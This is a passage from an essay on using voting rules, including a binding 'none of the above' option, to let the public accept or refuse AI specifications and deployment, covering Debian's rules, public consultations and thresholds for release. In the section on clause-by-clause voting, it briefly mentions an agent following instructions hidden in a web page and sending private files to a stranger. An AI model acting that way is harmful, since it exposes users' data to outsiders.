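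Jackson's repair makes sense for a committee of eight, where ties are common, but it would not protect S in the last example, because S loses to N by 45 to 55. Kristensen's repair would remove the incentive there, but it could also prevent the group from adopting an acceptable draft. In Voss's 39-ballot vote, X would win the count and then fail the test, so the group would adopt nothing, although 26 of the 39 accept Y. Others suggested different counting methods, including instant run-off to settle cycles.

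Kurt Roeckx, Debian's secretary at the time, replied that the problem existed in theory but not in practice, so there was little reason to change anything. Thue Kristensen answered that it could easily have happened in the committee's vote, even by accident, if upstart's supporters had sincerely preferred further discussion to systemd. *Re: Problems with the majority requirement* (2003) had already quoted a developer making the same complaint about the "knockout punch" of the default option. Debian's current rules include neither repair.

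Roeckx's reply is persuasive for large votes. In Debian's 2026 vote on AI-written contributions, Proposal 5 would have been dropped only if 78 developers had moved it from above N to below it. In the committee, one member would have been enough, and everybody could see which one. The danger is greatest when there are few voters, ballots are open and opinions are well known, as could be the case on an expert panel choosing a specification. Such a panel should vote in secret, or use a rule under which blocking a rival leads only to the fallback.

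### A drafter with no competition

The people who write the ballot can also influence the result. In a comment on *Debian decides on systemd—for now*, Felix (2014) discusses an analysis of the committee's first ballot, which suggested that systemd would have won if the ballot had covered only the init system. The ballot also asked whether other software could depend on a particular init system, and with those options included, upstart could have won.

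Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that research on manipulation has focused too much on tactical voting. The people who design a vote also decide who may take part, how to ask for their views and how to combine the answers. For example, a designer can include only allies or ask loaded questions.

An organiser who writes the only draft has power even if the vote is otherwise fair and N is binding. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants to spend as much as possible and needs a majority to approve the budget. Voters can only accept the official's proposal or take the fallback. The model applies equally well to a company that wants a permissive specification.

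Suppose drafts lie on a scale from 0, where the agent asks before every step, to 10, where it never asks. Of 100 voters, 30 think 2 is ideal, 40 think 4 is ideal and 30 think 6 is ideal. Each gives a draft 10 points minus its distance from their ideal. The fallback is worth the same number of points to everyone, and people vote for a draft that is at least as good as the fallback.

If anyone could add a draft, draft 4 would be the strongest, since it wins a majority against every other draft. But the company writes the only draft and wants it as high on the scale as possible. It needs the 40 voters in the middle, so it proposes the highest draft they will accept.

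| Points for the fallback | Draft the company proposes | Points from the 30 at 2 | Points from the 40 at 4 | Points from the 30 at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each draft passes by 70 to 30. When the fallback is worth 7 points, the company gets draft 7 adopted, although 70 voters would prefer draft 4. When the fallback is worth 4 points, the company gets draft 10 adopted, although all 100 voters would prefer draft 4. Romer and Rosenthal give a similar example with three voters and an old bridge. If the bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a replacement so expensive that all three would rather spend less.

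A company can benefit from a bad fallback even if it didn't choose it. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law usually fixes the fallback, and the official takes advantage of it. They warned that a plan to cut US government spending by making programmes start from zero at each review could increase spending, because legislators would approve almost any budget for a programme they couldn't bear to lose. Similarly, if people depend on an AI system, a promise to withhold it if N wins could help the company pass a worse draft, even though the promise may look like a strong safeguard.

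The model assumes that the official knows exactly what voters want, that everybody votes, and that there is only one vote. Howard Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A company that surveys its users might come fairly close to knowing what they want. Organisers can more easily avoid having only one vote, and voters who expect another draft soon have less to lose by rejecting the current one. Organisers can also weaken the drafter's position by letting other people put drafts on the ballot and by choosing a fallback that most voters would accept.

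### The rules against these tests

The table ignores ties and assumes that voters rank every option. "Screen, then choose" and "choose, then ratify" both use the Schulze method to compare drafts, and there is no second attempt if ratification fails. The last column covers only the trick of ranking a rival below N to help another draft. Even where it says "yes", voters may still be able to gain by lying in other ways.

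| Rule | Copies of a draft change nothing | More support never hurts | Voting never hurts the voter | Ranking a rival below N never helps another draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top-two run-off | No | No | No | Yes |
| Instant run-off | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Choose, then ratify | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Screen, then choose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approval with a majority floor | Yes, if voters tick every draft they accept | Yes | Yes | No |
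| Minimax | Only for pairs | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Borda | No | Yes | Yes | No |

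## What public consultations on AI behaviour have let people refuse

AI companies and researchers have asked more than two thousand people how a model should behave. The exercises described here covered single principles or single answers rather than whole specifications, and none offered a binding "none of the above" option. Participants could object in other ways, and a few of their objections changed a model or a text.

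### Voting on principles one at a time

Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in decisions about technology, let members of the public write one. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

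The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree with a statement, disagree, or pass. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

The researchers then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. They scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

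GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Each P is the estimated share of that group who would agree with the statement. Suppose 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so about 76% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% agreement in each group scores 0.74. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution had a score of 0.723, so the first statement would have been left out and the second included. Passing on a statement lowers its score exactly as much as disagreeing with it.

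*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair. Neither share can be more than 1, so a score of 0.723 means that at least 72% of each group agreed, and the larger group could not impose a principle that the smaller one opposed. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group gets no such protection. A principle that 5% of each group strongly object to still scores 0.90 if everyone else agrees with it.

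Participants could disagree with every statement they saw, but they could not produce an empty constitution. The researchers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and, partly to keep the training reliable, took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They reached 95 at a score of 0.723, which became the cut-off. If participants had disagreed much more, the cut-off would have been lower and the public constitution just as long.

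People also voted on each statement separately, which can hide a refusal of the whole document. If 100 people vote on ten principles and a different ten people reject each one, every principle has 90% support. But every voter has rejected one principle, and if that is enough to make them refuse the whole constitution, it would lose to "none of the above" by 100 to 0.

Participants also had little room to object to the system itself. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Every principle had to fit the form "Choose the response that...", which only makes sense if there is a response. The moderators would probably also have removed a statement that the chatbot should not exist.

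Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one gave more weight to objectivity and to access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

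The votes are good evidence that these participants largely agreed about individual principles. For the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. It is less clear that the model did what they asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

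### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that asked people about answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. Around a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions on sensitive subjects.

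OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This study came closer than the others to letting people refuse. Participants could mark any answer as unacceptable before ranking the answers, and they marked at least one in 4,901 of the 18,384 assessments. For example, 14 people assessed four answers to the question of whether people should stop eating beef. Nine of them marked an answer saying people should definitely stop as unacceptable, and five accepted all four.

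We can apply "screen, then choose" to these 14 assessments by treating the mark as a vote for N. The answer against beef drops out because a majority refused it. A neutral summary of the arguments wins among the remaining three. It beats an answer that treats diet as purely a matter of personal freedom by 7 to 6, with one person ranking them equally.

The mark differed somewhat from a vote for N. The instructions reserved it for answers that were unsafe or extremely poor, whereas a voter should rank a draft below N whenever they prefer the fallback, and there was no fallback here. One person marked all four beef answers as unacceptable and then had to rank them anyway. Their reason was "we all deserve good things", so it is hard to tell whether they meant to refuse all four or had misunderstood. Another person marked the answer against beef as unacceptable but ranked it second when asked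 which answers would be best for the world.

The 80% figure comes from the rankings, not from these marks. Someone who hated all four answers but ranked them in the same order as the reasoning model would count as agreeing with the Spec. The figure is therefore evidence that most participants liked the Spec's general direction, but not that they would have accepted the Spec itself.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

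OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not show participants the final proposals, and acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted. People need to see the wording before they can refuse it, even if a company promises to respect refusals.

### Writing criteria and criticising drafts

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports another part of the same study. After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things the chatbot should avoid. They could also write and rate their own criteria. This produced about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 questions.

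The researchers score an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it has a weight of 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10, and that nobody else saw, also has a weight of 10, so one person's objection can count as much as a criterion that 16 people rated.

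Each question also has a shorter list of no more than four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. Neither request made the short list. Hitzig and colleagues say these lists often reflect the dominant views in the group, so they are a poor guide to what a minority would refuse.

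In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two new answers a little over 60% of the time. The researchers used the scores to compare existing models, not to change them. The typical model met at least two of the four criteria on the short list, but this is little evidence of whether people would accept its answers, because an answer can meet three criteria and fail the only one that someone considers essential.

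The Habermas Machine lets people object in their own words. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small British groups discussing subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants wrote down their opinions, the system drafted a group statement, and participants criticised the draft for the system to revise. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

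That preference doesn't show whether a group would adopt the statement, because someone can prefer one of two statements and want neither. The experiments also weren't about AI behaviour. But the critiques have an advantage over a vote for N, because the drafter can learn from them what to change.

The table shows how people could object in each exercise and what their objections could lead to.

| Exercise | Way of objecting | Possible effect |
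|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Disagree with a statement | The statement stays out, but another takes its place |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Rank an answer last or mark it unacceptable | OpenAI considers a change to the Spec |
| CoVal | Give a criterion a negative rating | Answers that meet the criterion score lower |
| Habermas Machine | Criticise a draft | The system revises the draft |

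### The case for social choice

Developers combine people's judgments even when they don't hold a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots to behave well, people see two answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with that model. In the basic version nobody can pick "neither", so a person who finds both answers objectionable still pushes the chatbot towards one of them.

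*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes everyone's choices reflect a single standard, plus some noise. If 60 people prefer a cautious answer and 40 prefer a bold one, the method treats the 40 as mistaken. The paper argues that since developers already combine conflicting views, they should choose deliberately how to do it and draw on social choice theory, which has studied such methods for decades.

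They expect three benefits. The system would be fairer because it would take more people's views into account, a more varied group would be less likely to miss something important, and more people would support the result. The argument that a varied group misses less is strongest for questions of fact, which have a right answer. It is weaker for a choice between B and C, since voters may understand both drafts perfectly and still disagree. Greater public support is a plausible prediction, but a vote in which people could refuse nothing might not win much.

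One objection is that groups can be inconsistent, as the cycles in the 100-voter example show. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. Suppose such a rule must rank X above Y whenever everyone prefers X to Y, and its order of X and Y may depend only on how each person orders them. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator.

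Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theory also offers ways to deal with this, usually by relaxing Arrow's last condition. The Schulze method does so in the 100-voter example, ranking B above C when N is on the ballot but C above B when it is not. This drawback seems acceptable, because whether the group would refuse a draft is relevant to whether it should choose that draft over another.

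### Formal guarantees

Bachmann and colleagues accept the case for social choice but criticise Collective Constitutional AI for not using the field's results. They say the method "provides no formal guarantees". A formal guarantee is a property that holds however people vote, such as more support never hurting a draft.

The criticism is correct. At least 72% of each group supported every principle in the public constitution, but only because the participants happened to agree so much, not because the method required it. Taking part could even backfire. Since the groups depend on the votes, one new participant could shift the boundary between them and change the score of a statement that participant never saw.

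Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, which fills several places at once, as a city council election does. A common guarantee for such elections is proportionality, which gives a group with a third of the voters a say over about a third of the places. The smaller of the two opinion groups had about 35% of the participants, so under this guarantee it would have a say over about 33 of the 95 ideas.

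Proportionality would suit a council better than a constitution for one model, because council members can disagree with each other and still do their job, while a model has to follow all its principles at once. If the larger group objected to some of the 33 ideas, proportionality would put principles that most people refuse into the constitution. A group that wants both proportionality and a right of refusal would have to decide which takes priority.

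A smaller change to the existing method would guarantee that each included statement has majority support in both groups. The researchers could include only statements that score above 0.5, and accept a shorter constitution if too few qualify. With two groups, the score is the product of the shares that agree in each group, so it can exceed 0.5 only if more than half of each group agrees. The guarantee would apply to estimated shares, since each participant saw only some of the statements. Even so, people could then reject enough principles to leave the constitution empty.

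Bachmann and colleagues also recognise that language models may be too complicated for proofs, so they propose counting how often a model breaks a desirable property in practice. For example, researchers could compare an answer that ignores public input with one that uses it. If everyone prefers the first, the input has made the answer worse.

Huang and colleagues similarly asked people to compare their two models in conversation. The raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were. But the raters were paid workers from an online platform, not the people who had voted on the principles, so the comparison doesn't show whether the voters were satisfied.

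### Who gets a vote

An organiser can't let voters make the design decisions that Baum warns about, starting with who may take part, because someone has to make those decisions before there can be any voters.

The exercises chose participants in ways that may have left out people who would refuse. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, assuming this would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That still leaves a large part of the population, some of whom may have known little about AI because they wanted nothing to do with it. OpenAI's participants had to read English and be willing to spend a couple of hours assessing chatbot answers.

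Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect. Some, such as small children and animals, would need others to speak for them. If there are too many people to ask, organisers could pick a representative sample, as for citizens' assemblies, or let people elect representatives. People could also hand their vote to someone they trust, who could pass it on again.

Bachmann and colleagues also count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public, and say that people a system affects more may deserve more weight. A company could abuse this by giving extra weight to its best customers, so Bachmann and colleagues want such questions settled democratically too, for instance by a council that takes advice from experts.

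Baum's problem then recurs, because someone still has to choose the council. Organisers could make that choice less arbitrary by publishing their criteria before they know how anyone will vote. They could also recount the ballots with different weights. If B wins whether or not heavy users' votes count double, the weighting matters much less.

Conitzer and colleagues say that a question used to measure people's views should be natural to answer, informative about what people value, and usable in training. A free comment is natural and informative but hard to train on, at least with the methods available at the time. OpenAI's "unacceptable" mark does well on all three criteria, though it would be even more informative if participants knew what would happen when most people used it.

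### Who decides now

OpenAI makes the final decision itself. Its reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against product changes already under way, its safety policy and practical constraints. The company says it is less likely to adopt public proposals for changes higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users can't switch off. OpenAI likewise relied on its own monitoring when it withdrew a version of o4-mini in 2025.

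Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of their list of stakeholders because the developer decides what the system will be. They also point out that a system can treat its stakeholders equally by ignoring them all.

OpenAI has a serious argument for making the final decision itself. Its participants judged each answer on its own and didn't have to think about wider effects. Someone might reasonably want a chatbot to write erotica for adults but not consider how to keep it away from children. A persuasive political message that is harmless in one conversation could become manipulative if the chatbot sent millions of them.

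However, this is mostly an argument for asking better questions. A panel could hear about these risks before voting, and could vote on a rule instead of one answer. The argument also gives the company more reason to block a permissive rule the public wants than to adopt one the public has refused.

The need to act quickly is a better reason for the company to keep some control. If monitoring shows that a model is behaving dangerously, the company may need to switch it off the same day, without waiting for a ballot. But the company can keep the power to withhold a model at any time while giving up the power to release one that voters have refused.

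### What would make a vote binding

A vote binds a company only if the company has given up some choice. The easiest choice to give up is adopting a text that loses to "none of the above". This concedes much less than promising to adopt whichever draft wins, because the company can still reject the winner or write something else. Bachmann and colleagues suggest something similar for the technical design of a model. Developers could use people's preferences mainly to rule out designs that people object to, for instance with the proportional veto core, and choose among the rest themselves.

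The company would have to make its promise before the vote and say exactly what it covers. Voters would need to see the final wording, which OpenAI's participants did not. If reviewers change a clause after the count, people should vote on the revised text, again with "none of the above" as an option. Otherwise the company could put back what they had refused. An exception for spelling mistakes would be harmless, but someone outside the company should decide what counts as one.

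If a company promises to follow a vote but can ignore the result and lose only some goodwill, the vote is still a consultation. A contract with an outside body could let that body sue the company, and a law could let a regulator block the release. Either would be stronger than a promise in a blog post, though someone would have to be willing to enforce it.

Finally, outsiders would need to check that the model follows the text that won. Otherwise a company could adopt the cautious specification and release a model that behaves like the permissive one. In March 2026 OpenAI released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. An independent group could run similar tests on each new model and publish the results. The company shouldn't be the only one to write the tests, since a model can pass them and still break the rules in situations they don't cover.

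## Running a vote on a specification and on deployment, step by step

Suppose a company plans to release an agent that books travel and pays bills, and has promised not to adopt any specification that loses to "none of the above" (N). This procedure illustrates one way the company could run the vote. Organisers in other situations should change parts of it.

### Choosing the voters and the fallback

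The organisers start by deciding who votes, since the vote itself can't settle that. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them, as Baum points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

Here the company picks 1,000 adults at random from the countries where it will sell the agent, including people who will never use it. Baum's example of self-driving cars shows why it includes non-users. Passengers want to arrive quickly, while almost everyone else would rather the car saved energy, and programming alone can change a car's energy efficiency by 13%. An open vote among users is simpler and works well for a product that hardly affects anyone else, such as a note-taking app.

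The agent is new, so it has no earlier specification to fall back on. If N wins, the company keeps the agent unreleased for 90 days while an outside panel writes a new list, and then holds a second vote. If N wins again, the agent stays unreleased until the next annual vote. For a system that people already rely on, keeping the current specification in force in the meantime would be better.

### Gathering and merging drafts

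Debian's rules for proposals are a good model. Any developer can put a proposal on the ballot if five other developers sponsor it, and the discussion lasts two or three weeks. Authors can amend their texts, but if a sponsor objects within 24 hours, the text stays as it was. This stops an author from collecting support for one text and then substituting another. Nobody can amend or withdraw N. For a panel of 1,000, the organisers might ask for 20 sponsors per proposal, to keep the list short enough to read.

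Some authors may want to merge their drafts. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (2022) studies a rule they could use, which lets two groups join around a new proposal if every member of both supports it. Merging saves reading time but can hide what voters think. In Debian's 2026 vote on AI-written contributions, Matthias Geiger proposed a ban, Ian Jackson proposed a milder text, and each sponsored the other's proposal, according to Debian's record of the resolution. Because the texts stayed separate, the results show that voters preferred Jackson's by 213 to 88.

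The main alternative is for a committee of experts to write every draft. This is better when the subject is very technical or the text is needed within days, but it lets the committee control what people can choose.

### Setting the floor against none of the above

A draft stays in the contest only if more voters rank it above N than below. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for deciding which options a group consents to, where any number may pass, including none. They prove that a rule must be a fixed threshold of approval if it judges each option separately, treats all voters alike, treats options alike when every voter rates them equally, and never rejects an option because one more person accepts it. With a threshold like this, adding or withdrawing one draft can't change whether another passes, as long as voters don't change their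 minds about which drafts they accept.

The right level depends on the decision. Dong and colleagues mention 40% and 90% as possibilities. Two thirds makes sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

A majority floor doesn't protect minorities. Suppose 60 of 100 voters accept a draft, while the other 40, whose jobs the agent would take over, all refuse it and rank it last of three drafts. The draft passes. To deal with such cases, Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's veto test so that only people who refuse a draft can help block it. The 40 are 0.4 of the voters, and they all prefer the other two drafts, which are 0.67 of the drafts. The two shares add up to more than 1, so the 40 can block the draft.

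A veto like this is better than a plain floor when a draft harms one identifiable group, but it works best alongside a floor. In the 100-voter example, the veto would block P but not C, although 60 voters refuse C. Of those 60, 34 like C best of the three drafts and 26 like it least, so there is no draft they all prefer to C. Dong and colleagues favour a version that combines minority protection with a majority threshold.

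### Voting, counting and publishing

The panel then has two weeks to rank the drafts and N by secret ballot, and the organisers release no running totals. If there are more than about ten drafts, it may be better to let people tick every one they accept instead.

Officials drop the drafts that lose to "none of the above" (N) and apply the Schulze method to the rest, since copies of a draft can't affect the result. A group that cares more about avoiding refusals than about majority preferences could choose the surviving draft with the most acceptances. For a small expert panel whose members know each other's opinions, "choose, then ratify" is safer, because ranking a rival below N can't help another draft win.

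Finally, officials publish the pairwise table and the ballots, without names. Debian does this, and developers can check that the count includes their own vote. But a full ranking can identify a voter. Nine options can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so someone buying votes could tell a voter to put the last six in a particular order and look for that ballot afterwards. If this is a real danger, the organisers should publish only the table and a few extra totals, such as how many voters accept both of two drafts, which the table doesn't show and which matters a great deal when N wins.

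### What to do when N wins

Suppose 100 people vote on drafts X and Y, and N wins. This could happen in several ways.

| | Accept X | Accept Y | Accept both | Accept neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 47 | 45 | 44 | 52 |
| Broad refusal | 15 | 12 | 9 | 82 |
| Opposite camps | 47 | 45 | 2 | 10 |

X loses to N by 53 to 47 in both the near miss and the vote with opposite camps, but the organisers should respond differently to each.

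After the near miss, X needs only four more votes for a majority. The redrafting panel should keep most of the text and change whatever the 52 objected to most often in their comments. It should also check that X's existing supporters still accept the new version.

Small changes to the drafts are unlikely to help after a broad refusal. The panel first needs to find out whether the 82 object to these drafts, the company, or the agent itself. If most would refuse the agent under any rules, the second vote could be only on whether to release it.

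When the camps are opposed, 90 of the 100 voters accept one of the drafts, but hardly anyone accepts both. A slight change to X that wins over some of Y's supporters could lose as many of X's own. Whether a compromise can work depends on what the camps disagree about. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) treats voters and proposals as points in a space, where a voter supports a proposal if it is closer to their own position than the status quo is.

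Suppose a system's current specification is at 5 on a scale from cautious to permissive, and one camp wants 2 while the other wants 8. Any change that brings the specification closer to one camp's position takes it further from the other's, so no text can satisfy both.

Now suppose the camps care about different things. One wants the agent to have four more points of freedom, and the other wants four more points of record-keeping. If the current specification is at (0, 0), the camps are at (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each camp would reject the other's ideal text, which is about 5.7 away, because the current specification is only 4 away. But both would accept a text at (2, 2), which is about 2.8 away from each. The redrafting panel should therefore look for clauses that one camp wants badly and the other doesn't mind much.

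### When every clause passes and the whole text fails

Voters have to accept or refuse a specification as a whole, even if they like only parts of it. In *Programming and GR 2026-002* (2026), a Debian voter complained that all eight proposals about AI had "some truth and some falsehood" to them. Voters could instead decide each clause separately, but combining the winning clauses can produce a text that most people refuse.

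Suppose five voters decide what an agent may do without asking.

| Voter | Spend small sums | Send messages | Delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every clause passes by 3 to 2, so the assembled text allows all three actions. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each wanted to allow only one action, so they each disagree with two of the clauses. If voters find a text unacceptable when they disagree with two of its clauses, N beats the assembled text by 3 to 2. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes to explain this problem, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced.

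A compromise text that allows spending and messages but not deleting files beats N by 4 to 1, because voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each disagree with only one part of it. The assembled text beats the compromise by 3 to 2, which creates a cycle. Screening removes the assembled text. The compromise then wins, but only if somebody has put it on the ballot.

Drafters can always find a compromise of this kind. In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) prove that if the assembled text has t clauses, changing at most (t − 1)/2 of them, rounded down, is enough to produce a text with at least as many supporters as opponents. They also give an efficient way to find one. That means changing at most one clause out of three, or four out of nine, but it could mean 47 out of 95. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) suggests a similar voting rule, which chooses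 the compromise with majority support that is closest to the clause results.

These results assume that people support a text when they agree with more than half of its clauses. Real voters may care far more about deleting files than about small payments. Baharav and colleagues show that if voters disagree about which clauses matter most, every text with enough support can be very far from the clause-by-clause results.

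If all clauses matter equally, a majority can't oppose the text assembled from the winners when the winning side gets at least 75% on average across the clauses. For a majority to oppose it, more than half the voters must disagree with more than half the clauses, so more than a quarter of all the individual answers must go against it. In the example, the winning side averages only 60%.

Some clauses are harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose three voters consider three clauses, which would let an agent read private files, open web pages and send messages without asking. Each voter would allow two of these but not all three, because an agent with all three permissions might follow instructions hidden in a web page and send the files to a stranger. If each voter rejects a different clause, every clause passes by 2 to 1, but all three voters refuse the combined result.

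Nobody voted for that combination. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows more generally that the winning combination can be the one with the fewest votes. It also gives a real case from California, where no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. Clause votes are therefore useful as advice to drafters, but the binding vote should be on whole texts.

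### Voting on thresholds before the tests

The panel may like a specification but want the company to release the agent only if it does well in tests. Bachmann and colleagues propose that people vote, before development starts, on what to measure and which results the finished system must achieve. Their example is software that filters job applications, which people might accept only if tests show its bias is low enough. They suggest using multi-winner voting to choose a few measures and a rule based on the median to set the threshold for each.

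Suppose the measure is how often the agent does something irreversible without permission in a set of test tasks. Each of 100 voters gives the highest rate they would accept.

| Highest rate accepted | Voters who gave this answer | Voters who would accept this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never release it | 14 | – |
| 0.1% | 21 | 86 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 65 |
| 1% | 28 | 53 |
| 2% | 15 | 25 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |

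Officials sort the answers, with "never" as the strictest, and take the middle one. The 50th and 51st answers are both 1%, so the threshold is 1%. It is also the most lenient rate in the table that a majority accepts. A group that wanted two thirds to accept the threshold would have to choose 0.1%, since only 65 voters accept 0.5%.

The median gives voters little reason to exaggerate. If the ten voters who said 5% had said 100%, the average of the numerical answers would have risen from 1.35% to 12.4%, but the median would still be 1%. Voters can also answer "never", and if more than half do, the agent stays unreleased.

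Voting on several thresholds separately can bring back the problem with clauses, because most voters may accept each threshold while everyone finds at least one too lax. Bachmann and colleagues don't know of any research on choosing measures and thresholds together. A final vote between the complete set of thresholds and N is a practical safeguard.

People may also disagree about whether the agent has met a threshold, such as a failure rate below 1%. If it fails 8 of 1,000 test tasks, the measured rate is 0.8%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.6%. Bachmann and colleagues say the group may need another vote to settle such disagreements. The organisers can avoid some of them by deciding beforehand how many tests to run, who will run them, and whether the whole interval must be below the threshold.

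The main alternative is to vote on release after seeing the results. This is better when nobody can predict which failures will matter, but by then the company has spent a lot of money on the agent and has more reason to push for a yes.

### One ballot or two questions

The panel votes on deployment and the specification together, because the agent stays unreleased if N wins. The organisers could ask two separate questions instead, but the order of the questions might change the result.

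Consider the original 100-voter ballots, with N meaning no agent. This time, suppose the 26 voters who favour P would still rather have no agent than C, perhaps because they would have to pay for it.

| How the group votes | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment first, and the 26 expect B to win | Yes, 66 to 34 | C beats B, 56 to 44 | The agent runs under C |
| Deployment first, and the 26 expect C to win | No, 60 to 40 | – | No agent |
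| Specification first | C beats B, 56 to 44 | Deployment fails, 60 to 40 | No agent |
| One ranked ballot, with screening | B is the only draft to beat N | – | The agent runs under B |

When deployment comes first, the 26 have to guess which specification will follow. If they guess wrong, the group gets an agent that 60 of its 100 members would rather not have. When the specification comes first, everyone knows which specification the deployment vote is about, but B has already lost to C.

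Separate questions work better when different people should answer them, for example if a safety regulator decides on release and the public on the text. Asking about deployment first can also save months of drafting if most people oppose the agent under any rules. Asking about the specification first is better if people want to read the text before deciding on release, but the rules should then let the group try another draft if the first fails.

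Whoever chooses the order of the two votes may be able to choose the result. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite research showing that when a group votes on issues one at a time, a chairperson would need a lot of computation to find the most favourable order. But two questions have only two possible orders, so a company could compare them using a private poll. The organisers should fix the order before anyone polls the voters.

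### When to vote again

People vote on a specification with a particular model in mind, and the company may replace that model within months. Debian's winning text on AI-written contributions describes the project's position at the time developers adopted it, and says the position may change without another vote. Developers can still call a vote if they can't reach a consensus.

This works for Debian because any developer with five sponsors can start a vote. If a company had the same freedom, its specification could drift far from the text people had accepted. The company should therefore agree beforehand on what will trigger a new vote.

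| What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| It wants to change the meaning of a clause | Hold a vote on the new text, the current text and N |
| It has a new model that meets every threshold | Publish the test results, with no new vote |
| A released model fails a threshold | Withdraw it at once, and hold a vote before restoring it with a different threshold |
| It wants to use the agent for something new, such as medical advice | Hold a separate vote on that use |
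| 5% of eligible voters sign a petition | Hold a vote within two months |
| Two years pass without a vote | Hold a new vote |

New uses need their own vote because, as Bachmann and colleagues argue, people may accept a system for one purpose and refuse it for another. A released model can also get worse at its task without anyone changing it, because of changes in the situations it handles. An outside group should therefore repeat the tests every few months.

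Petitions let voters respond to problems that nobody foresaw. In Debian, ten sponsors who challenge a decision by the project's leader can put it on hold at once, and an immediate vote then settles whether the decision takes effect before the full vote. A company could similarly agree to suspend a change until the vote if 10% of eligible voters sign a petition against it.

The losing side could also use petitions to repeat the same vote every few months. To prevent this, the rules could require 60% support to replace a specification in its first year. A simple majority would still be enough if the model had failed a threshold, because voters would then have new information.
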